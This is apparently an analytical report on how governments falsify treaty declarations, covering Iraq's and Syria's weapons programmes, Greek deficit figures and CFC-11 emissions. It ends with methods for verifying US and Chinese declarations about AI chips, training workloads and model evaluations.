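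That autumn UNSCOM reviewed everything it had learned about Iraqi biology from inspections, talks with officials and foreign governments. It tried to draw up a material balance for equipment and for growth medium, the mixture of nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* reports that Iraq had imported 42 tonnes of medium before 1991 and that inspectors found 22 tonnes unused. If Iraq had no earlier stock, the balance is

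$$M = 42 - (U + 22) = 20 - U$$

Iraq therefore had to show a legitimate use for about 20 tonnes of the medium. It said it had imported the medium for hospitals, but hospital laboratories need only small amounts to identify an infection. *Unveiling the horrors* (Down To Earth, July 1995) gave the amount as 17 tonnes, perhaps because inspectors had not yet learned of some purchases. Either figure was far too large for hospital use.

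The amount of missing growth medium was too large to be a measurement error, and it strengthened the suspicion that Al Hakam, a factory Iraq presented as civilian, had produced biological agents. It did not prove that Iraq had made a weapon, because vaccine makers also grow bacteria and a government at war can lose track of its stores. Inspectors went on to interview more than 50 Iraqis. The Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the later war, quotes UNSCOM's conclusion that Iraq's biological declarations were "fundamentally wrong".

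The UN commission reported in June 1995 that Iraq had offered to resolve the biological questions, but only after the inspectors agreed to close every other subject (UN 1995). The offer suggested that Iraq had something to disclose. The Security Council would not consider easing its ban on Iraqi oil exports without a favourable report from the inspectors, so delay cost Iraq oil revenue. In early July, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for an offensive programme, but still denied putting them into weapons.

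### What Hussein Kamel's defection added

In August 1995 Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government, apparently worried about what he would reveal, gave UNSCOM a large cache of documents and said that Kamel had hidden them. It then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

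In October the UN commission reported that much of the new information contradicted Iraq's earlier declarations, which confirmed the inspectors' belief that Iraq was lying. The commission also reported that it had to revise some of its own assessments of what Iraq had done (UN, 1995).

Iraq had abandoned its complete denial of a biological programme a month before Kamel defected, though he often receives the credit for exposing it. His defection brought out facts that material accounting could not establish. Import records can show that growth medium is missing, but not which bacteria a factory grew or whether anyone loaded them into a warhead.

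Even then Iraq did not disclose everything. In December the UN (1995) commission reported Iraq's "long-delayed admission" of a full-scale programme, but also recent evidence of missile work beyond what the Security Council allowed. In January 1999 the UN (1999) commission said that it still could not verify Iraq's biological declaration. It could not even present a material balance, because it had "no firm basis for either side" of the formula. It did not trust Iraq's figures for what the country had produced or for what it had used and destroyed.

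### Why nobody believed Iraq in 2002

UNSCOM's inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. A new UN body, UNMOVIC, resumed inspections on 27 November 2002. On 7 December Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages in which it denied having any banned weapons. The American and British governments rejected the denial, and in March 2003 they invaded. Teams that later searched Iraq found some chemical munitions from before 1991, but no stockpiles.

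The denial was therefore true on the most important point. But a guilty government would have issued the same denial, and Iraq's similar denial about biological weapons in 1991 had been false.

The earlier deception also left Iraq with too little evidence to show what it had destroyed. In 1991 it had secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons instead of handing them over, partly to hide how much it had possessed. Iraq said, for example, that it had produced about 8,500 litres of anthrax and had got rid of it that summer. The inspectors could not confirm this, so they kept the anthrax in $M$, the amount missing, rather than $U$, the amount used or destroyed, just as they would have if Iraq had hidden it.

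UNMOVIC compiled a list of unresolved issues, starting with two documents from 1999, one of which focused on material balance questions. It then went through its archive, which included Iraq's old declarations. An entry on the list meant that Iraq had failed to account for something, but many politicians treated it as evidence that Iraq still had the weapon. That was an easy mistake to make because Iraq had a record of hiding things. Kamel had told the inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, but his statement could not fill the gaps in the records.

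Iraq's past lies only partly explain why American and British intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that it still had banned weapons. The agencies also relied on informants who made things up. During the new inspections, inspectors visited suspected sites for almost four months without finding a stockpile. This was evidence that Iraq had none, and the inspectors wanted more time. But a government that already expected concealment could take an empty building as a sign that Iraq had moved the weapons.

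Iraq could have made a true denial more believable by offering records of the weapons' destruction, physical remains and witnesses who were free to speak. It produced some of this, but late and incompletely. If UNSCOM had watched the destruction in 1991, Iraq would have had much better evidence in 2002 than another denial.

### Syria's chemical declaration, 2013 to 2024

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the following month, under pressure from Russia and the United States and to avoid American air strikes (Arab News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). It had to declare its whole chemical programme to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and let the OPCW verify its destruction.

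In 2014, Syria shipped out chemicals it had declared, and other countries later finished destroying them. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. But inspectors soon found gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly.

An amendment to a declaration may be an honest correction, particularly during a civil war, when officials can lose weapons and files. But a government that adds only what inspectors have already found reveals almost nothing new. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the organisation had raised 26 issues since 2014, and 19 were still open in May 2026. They concerned potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria had either not declared or not accounted for.

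Further chemical attacks made it harder to accept an innocent explanation for the problems with Syria's first declaration. In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three chemical attacks in March 2017, declare its remaining weapons, and resolve every open question about its first declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the convention's members suspended several of Syria's rights under it, but the Assad government still did not comply.

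For a decade, the OPCW could show that Syria's declaration was wrong but could not locate what was missing. Inspectors could find inconsistencies through samples and interviews, but the Syrian government decided where they went and which documents they saw.

### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government under Ahmed al-Sharaa had no reason to protect the old programme and wanted Syria to regain its international standing. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) described a comprehensive reassessment, including an inventory of all the programme's sites, equipment and munitions.

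Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations and judged that at least four of them might belong in the declaration. If the same share held for all the suspected sites, the old government would have left out roughly 20. This estimate is rough because the inspectors did not choose sites at random and had not finished analysing what they found.

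| Date | Discovery or result |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Inspectors sample decaying barrels buried in soil; laboratories later detect a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product |
| January 2026 | Inspectors take more samples from the barrels, which turn out to contain another agent; 75 undeclared cylinders are missing from a site in the Aleppo area |
| May 2026 | Inspectors find dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents |
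| August 2026 | The OPCW verifies the destruction of 42 of the bombs |
| Early November 2026 | Inspectors identify equipment that they believe served to produce or use chemical weapons |
| 23 November 2026 | Syria announces that it has destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification |

The new government added the 42 bombs to Syria's declaration before destroying them. According to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), OPCW chief Sabrina Dallafior said this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. A Syrian minister, Raed al-Saleh, made the missile announcement, according to *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026). Both articles are from Syria's state news agency, which has an interest in presenting the new government as cooperative, but the OPCW's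 reports support the main discoveries up to May.

The rockets included the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). At the UN Security Council in June, Britain called the finds further proof that Assad had tried to deceive other countries. Russia, which had supported Assad, questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself".

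The Russian objection has some merit, because the new government benefits from discrediting the old one and has controlled the sites since December 2024. But the OPCW had doubted the declaration for ten years before that, and inspectors can now compare munitions, laboratory samples, interviews with former chemical weapons experts and more than 60,000 pages of documents. A forger would have to make all of these consistent with one another. It is less certain who in the old government knew about each omission, though the documents may help settle that.

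Even with cooperation, nobody can yet say what fraction of its chemical weapons Syria declared in 2013. The Syrian army is still investigating how the 75 cylinders disappeared. The OPCW suspended its work in the country in mid-March 2026 because of the security situation and resumed deployments later in the spring. France warned in June that the finds were "only just beginning to reveal the extent" of the hidden programme.

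### Exposure without compliance

A detailed declaration such as North Korea's gives inspectors specific claims to disprove, unlike a blanket denial such as Iraq's. A government that understood this might prefer to declare as little as possible, so the rules need to require dates, quantities and locations.

None of the three governments told the whole truth even after its declaration was proved false. North Korea left the IAEA rather than let inspectors into a basement. Iraq badly wanted to sell oil again, but it admitted facts only a few at a time, usually when it could no longer deny them. Assad's government in Syria accepted the loss of some treaty rights and kept its bombs. Syria began seriously correcting its declaration only after the people who had written the false one were out of power.

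## How common deliberate falsification is: Greek deficits, CFC-11 and the research on self-reporting

The Soviet Union, North Korea, Iraq and Syria had unusually secretive governments, so their false reports may be a poor guide to how other states behave. Researchers disagree about how often states break treaties on purpose, and nobody has measured how often they falsify their reports. Greece's budget deficits and China's emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, show why such cases are hard to count. Both countries' official figures were badly wrong, but poor administration explains part of the Greek error, and nobody has shown that the Chinese government knew its figures were false.

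### The managerial view and the enforcement view

Chayes and Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. They attributed most violations to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skilled officials, or the years needed to make the changes a treaty requires. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report annual consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without help. If such cases are typical, treaty bodies should spend more on training and clearer rules than on detecting deliberate falsification.

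Abram and Antonia Chayes expected states to comply with treaties because governments negotiate for years to get terms they can live with, and officials tend to follow an existing rule rather than make the effort to reconsider it. But they called this expectation an assumption, since they saw no way to measure overall compliance. For example, they asked how anyone would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

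Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, called this the "managerial" view. They accepted that compliance was generally good, but thought this was mainly because most treaties require little of states. They compared states to a school orchestra that rehearses less without making more mistakes because it has switched to easier music. The 1979 SALT II agreement on nuclear weapons, for instance, let the two superpowers increase their warheads by 50–70%.

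They illustrated the point with a model of two countries that each charge a 100% tariff. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. The only penalty is a return to high tariffs. The penalty has to last two periods to sustain a 5% cut, and even a permanent penalty can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. A more demanding treaty gives each side more to gain from cheating, so it needs a higher chance of exposure or a harsher penalty.

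Downs and colleagues' most striking example of a demanding treaty is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. Japan's cruiser Atago and an Italian cruiser were both 20% heavier than their governments had falsely declared. Downs and colleagues cite a finding that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

Two of their other examples are weaker. They count the battleship Yamato, which was 95% heavier than Japan had announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired. They also count two American aircraft carriers that exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons. The US Navy relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack, and the managerial view predicts this kind of disputed reading.

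The two schools also disagree about oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, tankers discharged at least three times as much oil at sea as the rules allowed. Compliance became almost perfect after governments instead required separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port. Managerial scholars credit the equipment's visibility, while Downs and colleagues point out that a ship without the right certificate risked detention, which cost about $20,000 a day. Visibility and the penalty changed together, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

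Neither side counted false reports. Downs and colleagues give good reasons not to treat compliance with easy treaties as evidence of honesty under demanding ones, but their examples do not show how often states cheat on demanding treaties.

### Two misjudged Soviet cases

In a footnote to their spring 1993 article, Chayes and Chayes wrote that the whaling countries had "complied fully with the quotas" and that whale numbers had crashed because the quotas were too high. Their distinction between obeying a treaty and solving the problem it addresses was sensible, but that November Alexei Yablokov revealed the illegal Soviet catch.

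The quotas were too high for many years, but it was a mistake to treat reported catches as real ones. Soviet officials had edited the figures to fit the quota, so anyone who compared the two would find full compliance however many whales the fleets had killed.

The article is also wrong about biological weapons. The Chayeses wrote that the arms control violations the United States alleged against the Soviet Union each year were all open to dispute, apart from one illegally sited radar. Since 1984 those allegations had included an offensive biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin admitted to in 1992. An outsider could reasonably have doubted this accusation in the 1980s, but not by 1993, when the article was published.

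The best-known statement of the managerial view was therefore wrong about the two largest Soviet deceptions. These mistakes show how easily a successful lie enters the academic record as an example of compliance, though two cases do not show that deliberate violation is common. The 1999 review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, repeated the mistake about whaling more than five years after Yablokov had revealed the deception. GAO's staff had not checked the accuracy of the literature they were summarising.

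### What the auditors could count

GAO's *International Agreements Are Not Well Monitored* (1992) examined eight environmental agreements, including the whaling convention. One was not yet in force. For the other seven, the auditors looked at how many members had filed their latest reports:

| Agreement | Members that had reported |
|---|---|
| Whaling, ozone depletion, nitrogen oxides | 80% or more |
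| Dumping at sea, pollution from ships, endangered species, tropical timber | Under 60% |

Nearly half of the reports on ozone-depleting substances were incomplete. The auditors linked many of the gaps to shortages of money and trained staff in developing countries, which supports the managerial view. They also said that a missing report makes compliance hard to judge but does not prove a violation.

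The auditors could count missing and incomplete reports, but not false ones, because that would have required true figures for comparison. The treaties' secretariats generally had no authority to verify what members sent, but their officials believed they knew of any important problems. The whaling commission was in the group with the best filing record, and the Soviet fraud was still secret. But commercial whaling had largely stopped by then, so the commission's officials may have been thinking only of current reports.

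### Can reporting help if the reports are unreliable?

*Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) presents evidence that repeated reporting under the Convention against Torture slightly improves how governments treat people. Members must report to a committee of independent experts within a year of joining and at least every four years after that. The committee compares each report with other evidence, questions the government's representatives and publishes recommendations.

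The study covered 154 member states from 1988 to 2014. Creamer and Simmons measured the states' conduct with a score for protection from torture, political killings, disappearances and similar abuses. The score draws on outside accounts, so a government could not raise it simply by filing a flattering report.

Comparing states that report often with those that rarely do could mislead, because well-run states may both report more and torture less. Creamer and Simmons therefore estimated each state's chance of undergoing a review in a given year from its wealth, institutions, past conduct and other traits. They then gave more weight to states whose actual history was unlikely. In its simplest form, the weight is

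$$w = \frac{1}{P(\text{the state's actual review history} \mid \text{its traits})}$$

A reviewed state that had a 25% chance of review counts as four states, because it also represents three similar states that had no review. If the model is right, the weighting balances the two groups on every trait the researchers measured.

The effect of a single review was barely distinguishable from zero. Each additional review in a state's history was associated with a score about 0.235 standard deviations higher two years later. That is slightly less than Argentina's improvement between 2004 and 2005, when its president was purging the military and police leadership.

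The weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, such as a government's sincere wish to reform. Creamer and Simmons calculated that the effect would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if the states that underwent reviews would have scored more than about 0.1 higher even without them. That difference is well under half of the estimated effect, so the finding is encouraging but not secure.

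Much of the benefit may come from people who contradict the government. Between 2007 and 2014 the committee typically received more than five "shadow reports" from campaign groups and other outside bodies for each official report. In Latin America, newspapers covered the reviews and some legislators cited the committee's recommendations when proposing new laws. Creamer and Simmons argue that the process can therefore work even when the official report is evasive or inaccurate.

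Shadow reporting should work less well in a stable autocracy, where people who speak up risk punishment. Local groups were reluctant to send shadow reports about governments that tortured systematically. A Soviet whale biologist who had signed a promise to keep the catch secret could hardly have sent one to the whaling commission.

Creamer and Simmons also found that democracies generally admit shortcomings in their reports, while autocracies often whitewash theirs. Their earlier paper, *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), found that whether a state files at all depends heavily on whether its neighbours do, and also on its commitment to human rights and the capacity of its institutions. Neither study estimates how many reports contain deliberate lies.

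### Greece's deficit figures

European Union members report their government deficit and debt twice a year to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The deficit is normally supposed to stay within 3% of GDP. Greece had a history of errors in these reports. It joined the euro in 2001 after reporting a 1999 deficit of 1.8% of GDP, but in 2004 a new Greek government and Eurostat revised that figure to 3.4%.

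Much larger revisions followed another change of government in October 2009:

| Date of figures | 2008 deficit, % of GDP | 2009 deficit, % of GDP |
|---|---:|---:|
| April 2009 | 5.0 | 3.7 (planned) |
| October 2009 | 7.7 | 12.5 (estimated) |
| April 2010 | 7.7 | 13.6 |
| November 2010 | 9.4 | 15.4 |

The well-known rise in Greece's reported deficit from 3.7% to 15.4% exaggerates the misreporting. The first figure was a forecast, and a deep recession and election-year overspending raised the real deficit. The 2008 figures are better evidence of false reporting, because that year was already over when Greece reported a deficit of 5.0%. The final figure was nearly twice as high, although part of the increase came from a 2010 decision to count several loss-making public companies as part of the government.

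In January 2010 the European Commission reported severe irregularities in the figures Greece had sent in April and October 2009, including incorrect data and breaches of the accounting rules. It blamed poor statistical methods, but also unclear responsibilities and a statistics office that was not independent of the finance ministry, which left the figures open to political pressure. The Commission noted that revisions as large as Greece's were extremely rare in other member states.

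Greece's answer about its currency swaps looks more like a plain falsehood. In 2001 the government arranged swaps with Goldman Sachs that worked partly as a loan but did not appear in the national debt. When Eurostat asked about such deals in 2008, Greek officials replied that the state did not use them. Someone in the government must have known otherwise, though not necessarily the officials who answered.

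The Greek case gives some support to both schools. A better statistics office would have prevented many of the errors, but successive governments had a strong interest in keeping the office weak, and nearly all the large errors made the deficit look smaller.

After the 2004 revision, the Commission asked for powers to audit national accounts, but the member governments refused until July 2010. Eurostat can now examine the accounts of the public bodies behind a country's figures if it sees serious problems. Since 2011 the EU has also been able to fine a euro country up to 0.2% of its GDP for misreporting, whether deliberately or through serious negligence. It fined Spain €18.9 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had left health spending out of its accounts, and Austria €26.8 million in 2018 over accounts in the state of Salzburg. In both cases the EU found serious negligence but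 not intent.

Andreas Georgiou, a former International Monetary Fund economist, took over Greece's statistics office in August 2010 and produced the corrected deficit figure of 15.4%. Eurostat accepted it and has repeatedly defended his work, but Greek prosecutors charged him with inflating the deficit and so harming the country. The courts did not finally clear him until 2019. A court also gave him a two-year suspended sentence for sending the figures to Eurostat without the approval of his office's board. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied him a fair hearing in that second case.

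After seeing what happened to Georgiou, other officials who find an error in their country's reports may reasonably decide to say nothing.

### CFC-11 and the evidence in the air

Factories once used CFC-11 widely to make insulating foam. It damages the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol banned its production worldwide from 2010. By then governments were reporting almost no production. Scientists do not have to rely on those reports, because they can estimate emissions from the air:

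$$E = \frac{dB}{dt} + \frac{B}{\tau}$$

Here $E$ is the world's emissions per year, $B$ is the amount of the gas in the atmosphere, and $\tau$ is its average lifetime, roughly 50 years. The last term is the amount that sunlight destroys each year. If $B$ falls more slowly than it would from this destruction alone, some source is still releasing the gas.

In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in Nature that the decline in CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. It calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Old foam still releases CFC-11, and a change in winds can also affect measurements, but neither seemed to explain the whole rise. The evidence pointed to new production, probably in eastern Asia.

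A year later, also in Nature, Matthew Rigby and colleagues located the source more precisely, using measurements from stations on a South Korean island and a Japanese island. The stations recorded more of the gas when the wind came from certain parts of China. The team estimated that annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mostly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40–60% of the global increase.

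The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile contacted Chinese foam companies. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. One manager said local officials warned him before inspections.

If the gas came from new Chinese production, China's reports under the Montreal Protocol were wrong, but not necessarily falsified. The foam industry included many small firms with good reason to hide what they were doing. The officials in Beijing who compiled the national figures may have known nothing about it, though local officials may have known more. The air measurements that located the source of the gas could not establish who knew about it.

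The Chinese government denied that the problem was as large as the measurements implied, but it also inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about their level before 2013, according to two further studies in Nature in 2021. The fall shows that the authorities could reduce the emissions once they tried, but not that they had knowingly tolerated them before.

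The measurements worked equally well regardless of what officials knew. They did not depend on an insider or a change of government, and a false report could not have altered them.

### Why known cases do not give the true rate

A successful lie does not appear in any list of known lies. If states have filed $N$ false reports and outsiders have exposed a share $q$ of them, the number of known cases is $K = qN$, so

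$$N = \frac{K}{q}$$

Suppose ten cases are known. If outsiders expose 80% of false reports, there have been about 12 in total, but if they expose 5%, there have been 200. Historians can count the known cases, $K$, but they have no direct way to learn the share of false reports that is exposed, $q$.

Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate the size of an animal population from two partial counts. If one count finds $n_1$ animals, a second finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the total is roughly $n_1 n_2 / m$. In principle, the same formula could estimate the number of false reports from those found by intelligence agencies and those found by inspectors. If the agencies found ten, the inspectors found eight, and four appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 20. But the two counts must be independent, and inspectors often go where intelligence agencies send them, which makes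 the lists overlap too much and the estimate too low. The estimate would also leave out any deception that neither group could detect.

The known cases are not a random sample. The Soviet Union's true whale catches became known after it collapsed, Syria's hidden munitions after its government fell, and Greece's deficit after an election. Iraq had to admit inspectors after losing a war. A lie is much less likely to become known if the government stays in power and the lie is about something that leaves no trace outside its borders.

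Some biases make falsification seem more common than it is. Scandals attract more attention than accurate reports, and accusations can be wrong. American and British leaders, for example, rejected Iraq's largely true denial in 2002 that it had weapons of mass destruction.

More statistics on treaty compliance would not solve the problem by themselves. Simmons (2010) explains in *Treaty Compliance and Violation* that states choose which treaties to join and write them for their own purposes, so almost every study has trouble separating a treaty's effect from the motives behind it. The available corrections are highly imperfect. False reports are even harder to study because the falsification itself is hidden.

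A better estimate would require thorough checks on reports chosen at random, including those of states that nobody suspects. If a treaty body checked 30 such reports using a method that catches every lie, and found none, it could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of all reports were deliberately false. If the checks missed well-hidden lies, the estimate would be too low.

The EU's audits and the air measurements give a better idea of how common deliberate falsification is than a list of scandals does, because they cover states that were not already under suspicion. Both still leave gaps. The EU fined Spain and Austria for negligence, and auditors may not be able to prove intent when it exists. In 2019 the monitoring stations could trace only about half of the rise in CFC-11 to eastern China. Large parts of the world had no station close enough to show where the rest came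 from.

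## What rival states would declare about AI, and how the declarations could be checked

At the end of 2026, no agreement obliges the United States and China to declare their AI chips, data centres or training runs to each other. AI companies report to regulators and publish some figures voluntarily, and the two governments have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Researchers have proposed ways to check much fuller declarations. Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as states let them in, but most methods for checking how the chips are used need further development. AI training has become so efficient that fairly small numbers of undeclared chips now matter.

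### What companies and governments report now

The main reporting duties fall on companies. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations (individual additions and multiplications). California's SB 53, which applies from 10²⁶ operations, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Neither law requires a national government to report on its own AI projects, and the EU's does not cover military ones.

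Some companies publish more than the law requires. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI systems, how well staff oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company. But AI companies usually keep the amount of computing power used for individual models secret for competitive reasons, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

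The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Later that month Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American text, which calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and the Chinese text, which calls it AI.

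In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Their dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

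The incident channel comes closest to a declaration between rivals, since each government would report on events in its own country. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements do not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Until the two sides define a serious incident, a government that keeps quiet about one can claim that it was not serious enough to report.

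### Three things a state could declare

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers three kinds of claim a state might make: that its AI chips are where it says they are, that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and that the results of tests on a model are genuine. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments want an agreement, but that anyone who broke it would have the resources of a powerful state.

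In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider computing jobs that occupy thousands of AI chips for several months. They divide verification into checking that the declared jobs are described correctly and checking that none are missing from the list.

### Chips and sites

A state would declare how many AI chips it has, of which types, and where they are. A false declaration would understate the total or leave out a data centre.

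Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres, which may be difficult. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so their production and sales records are a good source of independent data. Inspectors would start with the kind of material accounting that they applied to North Korea's plutonium and Iraq's growth medium:

$$\text{missing} = (\text{made} + \text{imported}) - (\text{exported} + \text{scrapped}) - \text{declared}$$

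Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because people can count them exactly and give each one a serial number. Inspectors would still need reliable records of which chips had broken or left the country.

If China bought chips from a foreign manufacturer, other governments could compare the manufacturer's sales with China's declaration. The Chinese government could control the records of Chinese factories, so foreign inspectors would need access to those factories to check the chips made there.

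The first inventory would be the hardest, because states bought many of their chips before any agreement existed. Scher and Thiergart suggest establishing a starting point through declarations and inspections, or by monitoring factories, and then tracking the chips. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install security cameras to check that none were removed.

Alternatively, manufacturers could build chips that help to prove where they are. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time $t$, the chip is at most

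$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

from the server, where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip could be far away or the network could be busy. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. The method fails if somebody extracts the key, so the chips also need strong protection against tampering.

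A shortfall would not by itself prove a secret training run. A state that obtained chips in violation of American export controls might leave them out of its declaration to protect its suppliers, even if it used them only for work that the agreement allowed. The declaration would still be false, but inspectors would need other evidence to establish how the chips had been used.

### Workloads

A workload declaration would state what a set of chips did over a given period. The main distinction is between training, which means adjusting a model to make it more capable, and inference, which means running a finished model, for instance to answer customers' questions. If an agreement limited training, a state might falsify its declaration by reporting a training run as inference, listing busy chips as idle, or leaving out some of their working hours.

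*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a detailed record of this kind for companies, which governments could adapt. For each job, the company logs the chip type, the hours and who started the work, along with the code and data or the model used. It converts the hours into a common unit, because newer chips do more computation per hour. It publishes the shares of computing perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them.

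In one example disclosure, a company uses 64% of its compute for research to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. Another 2% serves customers and also produces training data. The rest goes to misuse filters, other research and idle chips. The plan is meant to show whether a company has moved compute away from making its models more capable, so the auditor has to judge what each job was for. Dean and Larsen admit they cannot define "capabilities" research precisely. Honest auditors could therefore disagree about how to label an experiment, and a wrong label would not always be a falsification.

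To check that no large training run took place, inspectors would subtract the chip-hours of work they had verified from the chips' total. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden run, those chips cannot have carried one out. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". Power meters can help to estimate the total, because busy chips use more electricity than idle ones.

Inspectors can verify individual jobs by re-running part of the declared work and comparing the results. They would do this in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code or data. If a share $f$ of the declared chip-hours is false, and inspectors re-run $n$ random samples, the chance of catching at least one false entry is

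$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

Suppose a state declares 500,000 chips and has disguised a run of 10²⁶ operations that occupied about 32,000 of them for three months, or 6.4% of the chip-hours. Inspectors would have about an 86% chance of catching it with 30 samples and about a 95% chance with 45. A run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy only 0.64% of the chip-hours, and inspectors would need about 465 samples for a 95% chance of catching it. These figures assume that a re-run exposes every false entry. They also cover only declared chips, since inspectors cannot sample work on chips they do not know about.

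Inspectors could also attach network taps, which record the data that chips send one another, and compare the traffic with the declared work. According to Scher and Thiergart, power readings alone would probably not reliably distinguish training from inference when a state was trying to deceive, though temporary access to the code would make telling them apart easier.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. When many chips train one model, they have to exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, whereas a chip that answers questions sends out mostly text. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The group can still serve customers, but it cannot take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would have to check that the link stayed slow, but they would not need to see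 any code.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic audit would not withstand a determined attempt to deceive it, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. In their examples, paced development reduces the share of compute devoted to capabilities from 66% to 20%, so a 6% error would not hide whether a company had made the change, but it could still hide a single run. With 500,000 chips, a 6% error would equal the compute of 30,000 chips, which could perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations in three months.

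### Model evaluations

States might also declare the results of tests on their AI models. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test how much a new model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the results were bad enough, the developer would have to deal with the danger before releasing the model widely.

A false declaration could give invented scores, leave out the worst results or report tests on a different model from the one in use. Another government could contradict it by running its own tests on the model, but developers do not want to give a rival their model, and the rival may not want to reveal its tests.

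One answer is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and prevents either side from reading the data inside. The developer loads the model, the other government loads its test, and both receive only the result. Inspectors also have to confirm that the tested model is the one in use. They can compare its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from all its internal numbers, with that of the model that serves users. Changing even one number would change the fingerprint.

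This would authenticate the result, but the test might still miss a dangerous ability. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is at an early stage, and that many important properties of models may remain impossible to verify. The American plan to exchange testing methods with China could help with this, but neither government would learn from it whether the other had reported its results honestly.

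### Which methods are ready

| Method | What it can check | State of development, according to the two overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Chips and sites | Could start immediately, given access |
| Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes | All three kinds of declaration | Need little preparation; effectiveness uncertain |
| National intelligence | All three | In use already; outsiders find the results hard to verify |
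| Slow links between groups of chips | Workloads | Probably need only minor changes to existing technology |
| Chips that report their location | Chips and sites | Need new or modified chips and better protection against tampering |
| Re-running samples, with power meters | Workloads | Unsolved technical problems; needs computers that both sides trust |
| Network taps | Workloads | Some versions could fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
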